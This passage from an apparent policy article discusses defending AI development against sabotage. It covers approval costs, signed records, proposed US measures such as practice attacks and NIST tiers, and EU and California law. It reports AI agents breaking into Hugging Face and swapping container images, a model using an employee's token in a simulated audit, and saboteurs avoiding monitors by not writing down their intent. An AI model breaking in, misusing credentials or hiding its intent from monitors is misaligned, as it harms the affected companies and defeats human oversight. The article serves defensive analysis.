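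OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The image swap had begun on July 9, so the alert might have come too late to prevent it. Monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they intend, which these agents did freely but a more careful saboteur might not.

### The price, and the harmful change that everyone signed for

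Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they recommend would slow researchers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Suppose a team of 50 engineers makes 200 changes a day, and a second engineer has to spend 10 minutes approving each one. The approvals would take about 33 hours a day, or roughly 8 percent of the team's time. If only changes to reward data, test code and release settings needed a second approval, and there were 10 of those a day, the approvals would take less than two hours.

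Teams also drop slow rules when they are busy, as LiteLLM did with its release approvals in the week of the attack. Tight access can also slow repairs, as it did when LiteLLM's staff had to wake the few people who could remove the malicious container images. Banerjee and Aarne see a similar trade-off in dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams. No single insider would know how to evade them all, but the filters might get worse, and the few people who still understood the whole system would gain power.

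An authorized person can still sign a harmful change. Jia Tan was authorized to publish XZ releases. An engineer can submit skewed reward data through the proper process, and an executive can order two people to approve it. Each hash, signature and log entry would be correct. In research, a colleague who approves a change usually sees a plausible explanation and a few edited lines. Even auditors who were looking for sabotage missed most of the planted flaws.

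Signed records still help investigators after tampering has occurred. If ByteDance had required a personal signature on every change to its shared files, its engineers would have had a list of names to start from. Such a list identifies accounts, so it can include an innocent person, as would have happened when Mythos 5 used an employee's token in a simulated audit.

Some checks work regardless of who approved a change. Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally planting examples that a data filter ought to catch. If those examples start getting through, something is wrong with the filter, even if two people signed every update to it. They also recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data, so that a company that later finds a bad model can trace which other models were trained on its output.

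### Policy proposals and legal duties

Banerjee and Aarne do not expect market pressure to produce enough of this work, and propose four actions by the US government. One is a program of practice attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while private specialists with varying amounts of access would try to corrupt a model on test systems, to avoid ruining a real training run. The program would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for companies with large federal contracts. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a government team used publicly available tools to show how poorly defended military networks were.

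They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards that cover tampering as well as theft, with three levels for different attackers. The lowest level would protect against insiders and groups of about 10 professionals with up to $1 million. The middle level would protect against about 100 people with $10 million over a year, and the highest against 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion.

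Their third proposal is a center where AI developers, data center operators and security agencies could share warnings. Companies would have legal protection so that they could discuss attacks such as data poisoning without breaching competition law. The fourth is new government research programs on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

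These proposals focus on companies that build the most advanced models. Standards for those companies would not bind a supplier such as LiteLLM, although the companies could demand better practices from their suppliers. A sharing center might have helped in July, when OpenAI took four days to link its own agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced.

Existing law covers part of the problem. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not mention tampering by staff. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, companies that sign the safety and security chapter must plan for insider threats, which include sabotage by models. The chapter's listed precautions include background checks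 and checking training data for signs of tampering.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification by internal or external parties. This covers an employee who edits the weights, but the requirement does not mention training data, reward data or evaluation records. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that knowingly published a falsified safety result. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only check left when an executive has authorized the change.
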